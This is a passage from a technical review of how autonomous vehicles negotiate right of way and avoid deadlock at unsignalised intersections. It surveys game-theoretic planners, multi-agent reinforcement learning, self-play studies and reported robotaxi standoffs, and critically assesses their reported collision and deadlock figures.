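Sinhmar and colleagues also ran the controller on six small wheeled robots with a normal speed of 0.2 metres per second. The robots did not communicate, but a motion-capture system supplied their positions, so the experiment did not test onboard sensors. Each robot's starting position differed by only 0.8 to 2.5 centimetres between two runs in which all six crossed in the middle. The passing order was 2, 4, 6, 3, 1, 5 in the first run and 6, 3, 4, 1, 5, 2 in the second, so robot 2 went from first to last. The robots also crossed at right angles and in a mixed arrangement of lanes.

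Those two orders show the instability well, but they would be awkward on a road, where drivers and pedestrians need to anticipate who will go. The controller does not account for right of way, and Sinhmar and colleagues suggest adding traffic conventions in future work.

### Growing a difference or learning an order

Neuromorphic decision dynamics needs much less preparation and information than the learned value function $V_{GT}$. It needs no solved games as training data, and a vehicle does not need to know another's route or receive its plan. Its only forecast is a straight line, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of neighbours.

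However, the equations of neuromorphic decision dynamics do not include the vehicles' total progress. They amplify whatever lead exists, while $V_{GT}$ can make a car give up a small lead if the pair gains from it. In the earlier example of a straight-going car and a turning car, $V_{GT}$ should favour the turning car when the two are level, whereas sensor noise would decide the order under neuromorphic decision dynamics.

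For two cars making the same manoeuvre, the methods should usually agree, because $V_{GT}$ also favours the leading car. The difference would matter more for a loaded truck that takes a long time to regain speed. Neither vehicle's evidence includes the time it would lose by stopping, so the truck may have to yield because it is due to arrive a tenth of a second later.

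## Cooperative planning and learning for many vehicles

The learned value function $V_{GT}$ handles only two cars at a time. Handling a whole junction is much harder because eight cars that need the same patch of road can use it in $8! = 40{,}320$ orders.

The training data would have to grow even faster. Kim and colleagues used about 2,000 solved games for each pair of manoeuvres to cover four quantities, the positions and speeds of the two cars. Eight cars have 16 such quantities, so covering them as densely would take $2{,}000^4$ games, or 16 trillion.

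Searching for a joint plan on the road is no easier. *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight vehicles that each choose among 15 combinations of acceleration and steering. Together they have $15^8$ (about 2.6 billion) joint choices at every time step, and about $10^{94}$ possible sequences over ten steps.

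### One objective for eight vehicles

A potential game replaces several linked optimisations with the optimisation of one common function, which helps greatly when there are many vehicles. But the usual construction requires the two vehicles in every pair to give equal weight to keeping clear of each other. In practice, a small car may stay well away from a truck whose planner gives little weight to keeping clear of the car. Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore allow a small error in the common function.

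Suppose vehicle $i$ alone changes its plan. Its own cost changes by $\Delta J_i$ and the common function by $\Delta\Phi$. The function is an $\alpha$-potential if, for every vehicle and every such change,

$$|\Delta J_i - \Delta \Phi| \le \alpha.$$

When the vehicles' plans minimise $\Phi$, no vehicle can cut its own cost by more than $\alpha$ by changing only its own plan. When $\alpha = 0$, the game is an ordinary potential game.

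Let $\lambda_{ij}$ be the weight that vehicle $i$ gives to being close to vehicle $j$. To build $\Phi$, Hu and colleagues add up the vehicles' individual costs and count each pair's closeness once, using the average of the pair's two weights. The error is then at most

$$\alpha \le T\,K_{\max}\,\max_i \sum_{j \ne i} |\lambda_{ij} - \lambda_{ji}|,$$

where $T$ is the duration of the game and $K_{\max}$ is the largest value of the penalty for being close.

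Rescaling the costs can reduce this error. Suppose the car gives the truck a weight of 3 and the truck gives the car a weight of 1. Multiplying the truck's whole cost by 3 makes the two weights equal without changing which plan is best for the truck, so minimising the new $\Phi$ gives an exact equilibrium. With three or more vehicles, rescaling removes the error entirely only if the weights multiply to the same number in both directions around every loop of vehicles, for example $\lambda_{12}\lambda_{23}\lambda_{31} = \lambda_{21}\lambda_{32}\lambda_{13}$. In a test with nine vehicles whose weights narrowly missed this condition, one vehicle could have cut its cost by 65 per cent before rescaling by changing only its own plan. After rescaling, none could cut its cost by more than 4 per cent this way.

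Rescaling also affects who gives way. The truck's time and effort now count three times in the common function, which favours plans that disturb the truck less. That is sensible for a loaded truck, but an inconsiderate driver would also gain priority by giving everyone else little weight.

An equilibrium chosen this way need not have the lowest total cost. Let $C$ be the sum of the individual costs and $I$ the sum of the closeness costs, counted once per pair. If the weights are equal within each pair, then $\Phi = C + I$, but the total cost is $C + 2I$ because each closeness cost applies to both vehicles. If no cost is negative, the total lies between $\Phi$ and $2\Phi$, so minimising $\Phi$ gives a total at most twice the lowest possible.

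Hu and colleagues apply the method to a crossing with eight vehicles, two from each direction, all going straight. At the start, wherever the paths of two leading vehicles cross, one is clearly nearer to the crossing point. However, each leading vehicle is exactly as far from one of its crossing points as a following vehicle from the other road.

In one run, the penalty for departing from the target speed was 30 times as high for vehicles on the major road as for those on the minor road. The major-road vehicles kept close to their target speed. The leading minor-road vehicles sped up to get out of the way, while those behind them slowed down and waited. Priority here meant that the minor-road vehicles did most of the adjusting, though they did not always go second. When the penalty was the same on both roads, the leading vehicles went first and the following ones yielded where necessary.

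The vehicles did not respond to one another as they drove. Each vehicle's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, used only the time and the vehicle's own state. The training program knew all the starting positions and optimised the policies together, which fixed the passing order before any vehicle moved. If one vehicle had stalled in the middle, the others would have carried on as planned. Hu and colleagues show snapshots from one set of starting positions and give no collision or deadlock rates, so their example shows that the method can produce a passing order for eight vehicles, but not how reliably it does so.

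### Planning one vehicle at a time

Lin and colleagues avoid the joint search with level-k reasoning, which economists use to describe people who think only a few moves deep. A level-0 player ignores strategy, and each higher-level player chooses the best reply to players one level below. Level-0 players usually act at random, which would be dangerous on a road. Lin and colleagues instead start with a cautious trajectory for every vehicle, calculated as if all the others would keep their current velocity.

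Each vehicle then plans at level 1 or 2, treating the lower-level trajectories as fixed and choosing only its own actions. Eight vehicles therefore have $8 \times 15 = 120$ options to consider at each step instead of $15^8$. Computation now grows linearly with the number of vehicles but still exponentially with the length of the plan, because each vehicle has $15^9$ (about 38 billion) possible action sequences over nine steps.

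Lin and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to keep longer plans manageable. The planner builds a tree of possible action sequences, simulates what might follow from each branch and concentrates on the branches that have scored best so far. It runs 300 simulations, skips unsafe actions and ignores vehicles whose paths do not conflict with its own. With so few simulations it may miss the best plan, but planning takes only about 61 milliseconds with eight vehicles.

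This is still predict-then-plan, with a hierarchy to break the symmetry. A level-2 vehicle can plan around a level-1 vehicle. But two level-1 vehicles each plan against a cautious trajectory that the other may not follow, so they may both go or both wait. Lin and colleagues assign levels according to how complicated each vehicle's situation is, including its distance from the conflict zone and the density of traffic. In a perfectly symmetric encounter, these factors are the same for every vehicle, so assigning the levels also requires a tie-break.

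In the first test, four vehicles started 18 metres from the centre of a junction and all turned left. The level-k planner had no collisions and got the vehicles across in 5.3 seconds on average. An ordinary tree search had a collision rate of 10.7 per cent and took 8.5 seconds. Planners based on Nash and Stackelberg games did worse on both measures.

The second test had eight vehicles, four turning left and four going straight. The "neither" column is 100 per cent minus the collision and arrival rates, assuming both rates count the same vehicles.

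| Planner | Collisions (%) | Arrivals (%) | Neither (%) | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k tree search | 0 | 95.3 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| Ordinary tree search | 21.6 | 65.1 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| Nash | 35.2 | 53.1 | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| Stackelberg | 47.8 | 34.7 | 17.5 | 14.3 |

Lin and colleagues show an example of deadlock under the ordinary tree search, with two vehicles almost stationary after 6 seconds, but they do not count deadlocks. The "neither" column therefore gives only a rough upper limit on deadlocks, since it may also include vehicles that were merely slow. Even the level-k planner may have left a few vehicles stuck. The study used only ten trials, and ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26 per cent per trial. Every planner could observe all the vehicles, which is an optimistic assumption for a busy junction.

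### Learning together and the credit problem

Another option is to train the vehicles with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts its policy to increase them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several vehicles learn in the same environment, so each has to adapt to others whose policies are also changing.

A vehicle that receives only its own reward gains nothing directly from letting others through. If all vehicles receive the same total or average reward, each has a reason to help, but it is hard to tell whose actions produced the reward, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

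Suppose 30 vehicles share the average of their individual rewards, and one vehicle improves its individual reward by $\delta$. The average rises by only $\delta/30$. If each individual reward varies independently by about $\sigma$ from run to run, the average varies by about $\sigma/\sqrt{30}$. The ratio of improvement to noise is therefore about 5.5 times smaller in the average than in the vehicle's individual reward, and detecting the improvement takes about 30 times as many runs.

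Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, simulated a four-way intersection that started with 30 vehicles and allowed U-turns. When the vehicles learned from the average reward of all vehicles, none reached its destination. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of connecting one vehicle's behaviour with the average reward.

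Vehicles that learned only from their own rewards did better, and 60.5 per cent reached their destinations. But they tended to rush into the middle of the intersection, where they crashed or jammed so badly that none could get through. This resembles the gridlock under the maximum-progress cost, although these vehicles learned their behaviour and could see their neighbours.

Coordinated Policy Optimization, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, mixes a vehicle's own reward $r_i$ with the average reward $r_i^N$ of the vehicles nearby:

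$$r_i^C = \cos(\phi)\, r_i + \sin(\phi)\, r_i^N.$$

At $\phi = 0°$ the vehicle is selfish, at 45° it gives both terms equal weight, and at 90° it considers only the neighbourhood. The angle varies between vehicles, and a second learning process adjusts its average and spread to raise the total reward of all the vehicles. The total reward is a poor guide for choosing each vehicle's individual actions, but here it is used only to tune these two numbers.

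With this method, 79.0 per cent of the vehicles reached their destinations. When vehicles considered only the neighbourhood, 66.8 per cent arrived, so a mixture worked better than either extreme at this intersection. The trained vehicles yielded, queued and, in some other road layouts, reversed to make room.

These figures are averages over eight training runs, so they are fairly reliable, but they count both crashed and stuck vehicles as failures. Peng and colleagues also measured crashes separately and found fewer with the coordinated method. They did not count deadlocks separately, so the rise from 60.5 to 79.0 per cent cannot show how much gridlock the method removed.

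Kim and colleagues also trained $V_{GT}$ on a shared reward, but they avoided the credit problem because a solver had already computed what both cars should do.

### A central controller that sends four numbers

*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) presents MAPS, a system that divides the learning between a central program, the Master, and a Worker in each vehicle. The Master receives the positions and velocities of all the vehicles and sends every Worker the same four numbers, each between −1 and 1. The Master and the Workers learn a meaning for these numbers during training, rather than having one set in advance. A Worker does not observe other vehicles. Once a second, it uses the four numbers and its own position and velocity to decide whether to raise or lower its target speed by 5 metres per second.

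Each Worker earns 50 points for crossing, loses 300 in a collision and loses 5 for each second in which neither happens. A Worker that stands still for a whole 50-second run loses 250 points. Crossing at once has a higher expected score than this unless the chance of a collision exceeds 86 per cent, so the rewards strongly discourage deadlock.

The Master's reward is the lowest reward among the vehicles that have not yet finished. If one of three Workers hits another vehicle while the other two are still driving, the Master loses 300 points. If its reward were the average instead, it would lose only about 103. When Lifshits and colleagues replaced the lowest reward with the average, the success rate in evaluation fell to 80 per cent.

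The tests of MAPS covered 72 scenarios with five vehicles each. Three vehicles were learners, and the other two drove at a constant 20 metres per second. The two baselines were QMIXwD and VN-MADDPG. QMIXwD splits a joint value into contributions from each vehicle and learns partly from demonstrations. VN-MADDPG trains one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. All three systems trained for 900 runs.

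| System | Success (%) | Collisions in 100 test runs | Collisions in training | Average crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | 100 | 0 | 21 | 7.8 |
| QMIXwD | 69 | 31 | 147 | 13.2 |
| VN-MADDPG | 65 | 35 | 132 | 12.7 |

A run succeeded only if all the vehicles crossed without a collision within 50 seconds. Lifshits and colleagues count every unsuccessful run as a collision, so the 31 and 35 collisions may include runs that timed out or deadlocked. The perfect score does rule out both deadlock and collisions in those 100 runs, but the test runs came from the same 72 scenarios as training, and each system was trained with only one random seed.

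MAPS's training schedule may also explain much of its lead. Training for the version in the table started with one learning vehicle and then added two more. When Lifshits and colleagues trained MAPS in a single phase, it succeeded in only 80 per cent of runs, much closer to the baselines.

It is also unclear how much the coordination depends on the four numbers. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers, the average reward fell from 56.6 to 25.7. Since a single collision subtracts 300 points, most of those runs must still have ended without one. The Workers may have learned speeds that suited the familiar scenarios whatever the Master sent. But replacing the numbers with zeros lowered the average reward to −304.7, so the Workers certainly depended on the signal in some way.

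After training with three learners, MAPS still worked fairly well with five, succeeding in 94 of 100 runs. The researchers found that all six failures were collisions, so none of these runs ended in deadlock either. The design still needs a working link to the Master, whose network accepts at most five vehicles.

### Yielding without a cooperative reward

Larger experiments with self-play, in which a policy trains among copies of itself, suggest that vehicles do not need a reward for helping others, despite the poor results of the selfish learners in 2021. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so training becomes harder without anyone designing harder scenarios.

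Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, all controlled by a single neural network. Each vehicle is rewarded for reaching its own goals and keeping to its lane, but not for other vehicles' progress, and is penalised for collisions, harsh driving and running red lights or stop signs.

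Even so, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the vehicles learned to take turns at merges, manage uncontrolled intersections and resolve occasional gridlocks. This is plausible because, as in the Go/Yield game, even a selfish car does best to yield if the other car is going. Gigaflow also varies the reward weights between vehicles, so two vehicles in the same position often behave differently, which helps to break ties. The policy learns from long-term rewards, so it does not have the one-second horizon that contributed to gridlock under the maximum-progress cost.

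The clearest measurements come from two tests of merging. In the first, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After a billion training steps (a step is one vehicle's experience of one moment), only the vehicles on the right got past. After 100 billion, vehicles from every lane did so reliably in 100 runs. In the second, three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, and all the vehicles succeeded reliably only after a trillion steps. Success meant getting through, so these results are evidence that the vehicles avoided deadlock as well as collisions. For uncontrolled intersections, the evidence is a description of what the vehicles did during training, not a success rate.

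Gigaflow's best-known result is an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, meaning collisions or leaving the road. A vehicle that stood still at a junction would not count as an incident, so the result provides little information about gridlock.

The amount of practice may explain much of the contrast with the selfish learners of Peng and colleagues. Those vehicles had a little over 2,000 hours of driving experience between them, whereas Gigaflow's had 9,500 years, about 40,000 times as much. The simulators and rewards also differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to practice alone.

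In a smaller experiment, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*) measured yielding directly, using a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They, too, gave no reward for helping others and no penalty for crossing a give-way line. Once training had covered 57 years of driving experience, they set up 63 encounters in which a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line would collide if both kept their speed.

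None of the encounters ended in a collision. The main-road vehicle yielded in 59 per cent of them and the side-road vehicle in the other 41 per cent, so there was apparently no deadlock. With 63 runs, however, the true rate of either failure could still be almost 5 per cent.

The vehicles had learned to yield, but not to follow the give-way rule. A split of 59% to 41% in 63 encounters is compatible with chance. When Sisask and colleagues hid the give-way lines from the vehicles, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The policy probably decides which vehicle goes first from their positions and speeds and the shape of the road. That works between copies of the same policy, because both have learned the same habits, but a driver on the main road would not expect to give way.

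Other self-play studies often combine several kinds of failure in a single score. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count a run as successful only if the vehicle reaches its goal in time without colliding or leaving the road. They varied the number of training maps and tested the policies among vehicles controlled by a standard car-following model. Without human driving data, the score rose from 0.30 with 10 maps to 0.89 with 50,000, while the collision rate fell from 46.6 to 7.6 per cent. If the score is the share of successful runs, about 11 per cent still failed with 50,000 maps. Subtracting the collisions leaves about 3 per cent for vehicles that left the road, were too slow or got stuck, so this figure is only an upper limit on deadlock.

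Some tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, record blocked vehicles separately from collisions and timeouts. Vehicles driven by the policies of Sisask and colleagues became blocked in 17 per cent of scenarios. Sometimes the vehicle stopped in a tight bend that it had room to complete, so not every blocked vehicle was in a deadlock. In other cases, it pulled out to pass a vehicle ahead and met an oncoming one. Both braked in time, but neither backed up or moved aside. CARLA's own software drove the oncoming vehicle, so it had not learned the policy's habits.

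Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found a related problem when they tested Gigaflow's policy in CARLA. Gridlocks caused by the simulator's own traffic accounted for 33 per cent of the policy's recorded infractions. The policy had learned to clear occasional gridlocks among its copies, but it could not make CARLA's vehicles cooperate.

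## Vehicles with different software, and human drivers

In October 2026, robotaxis from three companies blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, lined with parked cars on both sides. A bystander filmed a Waymo facing a box-shaped vehicle from Amazon's Zoox, with a Tesla Cybercab caught in the same jam. 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, relays the filmer's account that the Waymo kept inching forward while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up to make room and moved forward again without clearing the road. If that account is right, the jam was closer to a livelock than a deadlock.

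快科技 attributes the standoff to three separate algorithms that cannot negotiate with one another. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a short blog post with a video of the three cars, suggests that robotaxis trained to cope with erratic human drivers are now meeting other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. Both explanations are guesses, since neither the cause of the standoff nor the planners' objectives are public. One of the cars may simply have had no room to reverse.

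Two other encounters in Austin look similar. A Tesla robotaxi and a Waymo met at a narrow gap in the road and took five minutes to resolve the standoff, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*. In November 2026, a Cybercab was caught between two Waymos. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) quotes the Cybercab's passenger, who wrote that one Waymo had turned into the wrong lane while the other came up from behind. A driving error seems to have started that standoff, but one of the vehicles still had to back up. The A-DRIVE procedure would probably have chosen the Waymo in the wrong lane to do so, since the Cybercab had a car behind it.

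Shared software does not prevent standoffs either. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes a video from November 2024 in which two Waymos are stuck behind an Amazon van. A third has stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, with a fourth behind it. All four presumably run much the same software. Because there are two cars on each side, a rule based on the number of cars would not determine which side should reverse.

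A video of three Waymos in San Francisco in December 2025 is weaker evidence, because the cars may have stopped after two of them touched. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* mentions that two of the cars seemed to have hit each other, and Waymo confirmed to Zhou that they had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn. Waymo was providing about 450,000 paid rides a week by then, and a handful of popular videos shows that standoffs happen but not how often.

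### When two conventions meet

Two fleets can each have a convention that works perfectly well and still get stuck when they meet. Suppose one company's cars give priority to the car on the right, and another's to the car nearer the junction. The westbound car comes from the northbound car's right, which leads to these outcomes:

| Northbound car's rule | Westbound car's rule | If the westbound car is nearer | If the northbound car is nearer |
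|---|---|---|---|
| Right first | Right first | Westbound goes | Westbound goes |
| Nearest first | Nearest first | Westbound goes | Northbound goes |
| Nearest first | Right first | Westbound goes | Both go |
| Right first | Nearest first | Westbound goes | Both wait |

Replanning does not end the double wait, because the cars' sides and distances stay the same while they stand still.

If either car is equally likely to be nearer and to have either company's software, an encounter between the two fleets goes well half the time. Both cars go in a quarter of encounters and both wait in another quarter. With the payoffs from the Go/Yield game, each car's average is

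$$\tfrac12(-1.5) + \tfrac14(-20) + \tfrac14(-5) = -7.$$

Cars that share a convention average −1.5, and cars that choose at random with the mixed equilibrium's probabilities average about −4.5. In this example, cars with clashing conventions therefore do worse than cars that choose at random.

A small fleet suffers most when conventions differ. If a newcomer's cars make up 5 per cent of the automated traffic, about 95 per cent of their encounters with automated cars are with the other fleet, so the newcomer has good reason to adopt the existing convention even if its own is better. But it can only do so if it knows that convention. A passing order stored in a neural network is much harder to copy than a written rule, whether the order comes from the role codes and solver habits behind $V_{GT}$ or from self-play.

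Communication helps only if the cars can use it to reach an agreement. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the four levels of cooperation in a Society of Automotive Engineers standard: sharing one's state, sharing one's intentions, seeking agreement and following instructions. The maximum-progress cars in the study by Kim and colleagues shared their intentions, which is the second level, but still gridlocked.

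Researchers have done little testing even of how driving systems interact with copies of themselves. Cheng and colleagues described their 2025 search for deadlocks as the first study of how well driving systems cooperate, and counted the deadlocks for each system separately. Testing for clashing conventions would require putting different systems at the same junction.

### How much a stranger's delay should count

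Without a common convention, a car has to judge how likely the other is to give way. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight that a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. Researchers often write it as an angle $\varphi$:

$$u = \cos(\varphi)\,u_{\text{own}} + \sin(\varphi)\,u_{\text{other}}.$$

Peng and colleagues combined a vehicle's reward with its neighbours' in the same way, using an angle of 0° for a selfish driver and 90° for a pure altruist. A negative angle describes a competitive vehicle, which benefits from its neighbours' losses.

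Consideration for others does not by itself determine who goes first. In the Go/Yield game, even a driver who cares only about the other car should go if the other yields, because the other car loses 5 points if both wait but only 3 if it waits alone. At every angle from 0° to 90°, the best reply is to do the opposite of what the other car does, so two altruists can get stuck waving each other through.

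The angle does change how a driver should act when the other car's choice is uncertain. If the other car goes with probability $p$, going is the better choice only when

$$p < \frac{5\cos\varphi + 2\sin\varphi}{22(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)}.$$

This limit is 23 per cent for a selfish driver, 16 per cent for one who weighs both outcomes equally and 9 per cent for a pure altruist. When two drivers each estimate a 20 per cent chance that the other will go, both go if they are selfish, both yield if they are considerate, and in a mixed pair the selfish one goes first. At −45°, where a driver cares only about doing better than the other, going is best whatever the other does.

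Differences between drivers can therefore settle an encounter if each can tell what kind of driver the other is. Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021), in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, trained simulated cars to do this in a setting much like the Austin street. Two cars with equal rights, travelling in opposite directions, had to get past each other on a narrow road without communicating. The researchers varied how cooperative each car was and hid this from the other car, which had to judge it from the first car's driving.

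The trained cars got through more than 99 per cent of the time, and they also handled driving policies that were absent from their training. This supports training with varied partners instead of only copies of the same policy. However, the researchers chose the unfamiliar policies and tested them in simulation, and another company's robotaxi may differ from them in ways the researchers did not anticipate.

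### Wrong beliefs about the other car

It is harder for a car to judge an unfamiliar car that is also judging it. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) studies two cars that do not know how aggressive the other is. Each car's cost includes a penalty for being close to the other car, multiplied by a weight $\theta$, which is low for an aggressive car. Each car observes how the other accelerates and adjusts its estimate of the other's $\theta$ to fit.

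Many methods simplify this by assuming that the other car already knows the planning car's $\theta$. Suppose the northbound car is aggressive, but the westbound car takes it for a cautious one and drives on. The northbound planner assumes that the westbound car knows it is facing an aggressive car, and so infers that the westbound car must be very aggressive to drive on anyway. The northbound car therefore brakes, which seems to confirm the westbound car's mistaken belief that the northbound car is cautious.

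In N-PACE, the method Soltanian and Zhang propose, each car also tracks the other's current beliefs about it. The signalling version adds a penalty of $\eta(\hat\theta - \theta)^2$ to a car's objective, where $\hat\theta$ is the other car's predicted estimate of its $\theta$ and $\eta$ sets how much a wrong estimate matters. This gives the car a reason to drive in a way that reveals its intentions. Soltanian and Zhang simulated 300 crossings with randomly drawn values of $\theta$, running each with several methods.

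| Method | Collisions in 300 runs | Average crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars know each other's $\theta$ | 0 | 1.50 |
| Each assumes the other knows its $\theta$ | 13 | 1.59 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.60 |
| N-PACE with signalling ($\eta = 1$) | 0 | 1.50 |
| Each plans for the worst case | 2 | 1.65 |

Signalling worked almost as well as full knowledge, though the cars had to accelerate and brake harder. With a weaker signal ($\eta = 0.1$), one run ended in a collision. A true collision rate of about 1 per cent could still produce zero collisions in 300 runs.

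The same kind of mistake could cause deadlocks, though Soltanian and Zhang did not count them. In a related merging test, each car began by assuming that the other was cautious, making both more likely to go. Both would be more likely to wait if each initially assumed the other was aggressive.

N-PACE requires each car to know how the other learns and roughly what it believed at the start. The merging test suggests that the assumed starting belief can be fairly inaccurate. In 50 runs with errors of up to 70 per cent in that belief, the estimates still converged on the right values, although larger errors began to make them diverge. But competing companies may not want to reveal how their planners learn, and a human driver has no published learning rule. Soltanian and Zhang leave the problem of working out how the other car learns to future research.

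### Crossing first is not the same as avoiding deadlock

A car can also learn what the other driver will do by acting and observing the response. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) compares several forms of MPC that differ in how they treat the other driver. Robust MPC prepares for the worst that the other car could do. Reactive branch MPC plans for both a cautious and an aggressive reaction. Implicit dual MPC also updates its belief about the driver and accounts for what its own actions will reveal.

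In one simulated merge, the car with dual MPC accelerated briefly, detected that the other car was yielding and merged ahead of it, whereas cars with the other planners merged behind it. But dual MPC took 1.15 seconds per plan on average in the merging tests, about 24 times as long as robust MPC. Qi, Aori and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to choose between the three planners at each step. The network chose dual MPC in only 1.4 per cent of steps.

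At an unsignalised intersection, the car crossed first in the following shares of runs:

| Planner | Crossed first (%) |
|---|---|
| Robust MPC | 2.6 |
| Reactive branch MPC | 23.9 |
| Switching | 46.2 |
| Implicit dual MPC | 48.5 |

These figures do not measure how well the planners avoid deadlock, because a car that crosses second gets through too. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the shares of runs in which each car crosses first, and $g$ the share in which neither crosses. Then

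$$f_1 + f_2 + g = 1.$$

With robust MPC, $f_1$ is 2.6 per cent, so $g$ could be anywhere from zero to 97.4 per cent. The merging tests suggest that $g$ was low, because the car with robust MPC went ahead of the other in only 1 per cent of runs, but it took 5.9 seconds on average to complete the manoeuvre, compared with 4.7 seconds with switching.

A higher first-crossing rate is not necessarily better for traffic as a whole, since one car can go first only if the other does not. In the merging tests, half of the other drivers were cautious and half were aggressive. If the intersection tests used the same mix, a rate of 46 to 49 per cent means the car went first against nearly every driver willing to yield. This helps its passengers, but the rate could not go much higher without forcing aggressive drivers to give way.

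The simulated drivers reacted to the car but did not test it in return. Two cars with the probing planner might each accelerate briefly, see the other do the same, conclude that it is aggressive and hold back. Two robust planners might also wait for each other, since each prepares for the other's worst possible move. Qi, Aori and colleagues did not test either pairing.

### Giving way among human drivers

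A car can help traffic by giving way even when it has priority. Yan, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a central controller to decide when connected automated cars should give up their right of way to other vehicles, including human-driven ones. In simulations with artificial and real traffic data, the controller significantly improved the flow of mixed traffic.

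A car that gives up its priority can reduce the total delay. Suppose a car on the main road slows down to let four cars out of the side road. If it and the two cars behind it each lose 3 seconds, and the side-road cars each save 10, the main road loses 9 seconds in total and the side road saves 40. With ten cars behind the yielding car and only one waiting, the main road loses 33 seconds and the side road saves 10, so the controller needs to observe the traffic. The drivers on the side road also have to understand the offer. If they keep waiting because the main road has priority, the result is a standstill that following the priority rule would have prevented.

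Fang and colleagues tested a potential game designed for automated and human drivers together. In simplified notation, their planner maximises

$$S = \sum_i w_i\,\alpha_i\,r_i + \sum_{i<j} \frac{w_i + w_j}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta_i + \beta_j}{2}\;|t_i - t_j|.$$

Here $r_i$ rewards vehicle $i$'s own progress and comfort, and $t_i$ is its time to the point where the paths cross. The second sum rewards vehicles for arriving at different times, so it favours increasing a small lead. The weight $w_i$ is larger for vehicles that have more effect on the others, such as those already inside the junction. The planner estimates how much a human driver cares about progress ($\alpha_i$) and about keeping clear ($\beta_i$), and corrects the estimate whenever the driver does something unexpected. $S$ averages unequal weights, so it generally matches each driver's own gains and losses only approximately, as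 in the α-potential games of Hu and colleagues.

Fang and colleagues simulated about eight vehicles per run at an unsignalised intersection, with human drivers modelled on observations from Shanghai. A run succeeded if all the vehicles crossed within 40 seconds without a collision. The table gives percentages of 100 runs for each share of automated cars. The last row is the remainder after successes and collisions, assuming both rates come from the same runs.

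| | 37.5% automated | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with fixed weights | 79 | 87 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| Success with adaptive weights | 93 | 93 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Collisions with adaptive weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not across in 40 seconds, adaptive weights | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Adapting to individual drivers helped most where there were many drivers. The last row gives an upper limit on deadlock, since some of the vehicles it counts may only have been slow.

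The researchers also tested six rival methods. Five of them succeeded less often as cautious automated cars replaced human drivers, mainly because traffic slowed down. But the junction became safer, and when all the cars were automated, none of the methods caused a collision. Every remaining failure was a run in which some car had not crossed within 40 seconds.

### A field test with one human driver

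Fang and colleagues also ran trials with real cars at a test site. In the first trial, two automated cars ran the software of an unnamed driving startup, and an experienced human drove a third. All three accelerated for the first 8 seconds. At about 10 seconds they came close together, braked abruptly and stopped in a deadlock. The human soon drove off, but the two automated cars stayed stopped until their safety drivers took over, one at about 24 seconds and the other at about 35.

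This closely resembles the simulated gridlock under the maximum-progress cost, where two cars also accelerated towards the junction until they had to brake hard. However, the startup's objective is unknown, so the cause may have been different. The two automated cars remained stuck after the human left, which suggests that by then they were blocking or waiting for each other.

Fang and colleagues added three simulated human-driven cars to the trial of their own planner. All six vehicles got through the intersection. When one of the simulated drivers kept accelerating, the planner classified the driver as aggressive and directed an automated car to slow down. The human driver in the real car received recommended speeds but was free to ignore them. This driver considered speeding up, but noticed several fast-approaching vehicles a second later and decided to follow the recommendation.

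Fang and colleagues conclude that their method effectively prevents deadlocks, but the two trials differed too much to support this. They had different vehicles and starting positions, and in the second, the human's car was connected to the planner and received its advice. The second trial shows that the method can run on real cars ten times a second, and that a driver may accept its advice. To show that the planner prevented the deadlock, the researchers needed to run it repeatedly from the starting positions that trapped the startup's cars, ideally both with and without advice to the human.

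### Can other drivers exploit a car that yields?

Other drivers could take advantage of considerate planners. Fang and colleagues' planner gives a driver who seems aggressive a larger $\alpha_i$, which gives that driver's progress more weight in the total. A driver could therefore gain priority just by accelerating towards the junction. GamePlan ranks aggressive drivers first, which encourages the same behaviour unless the risk of moving early deters drivers.

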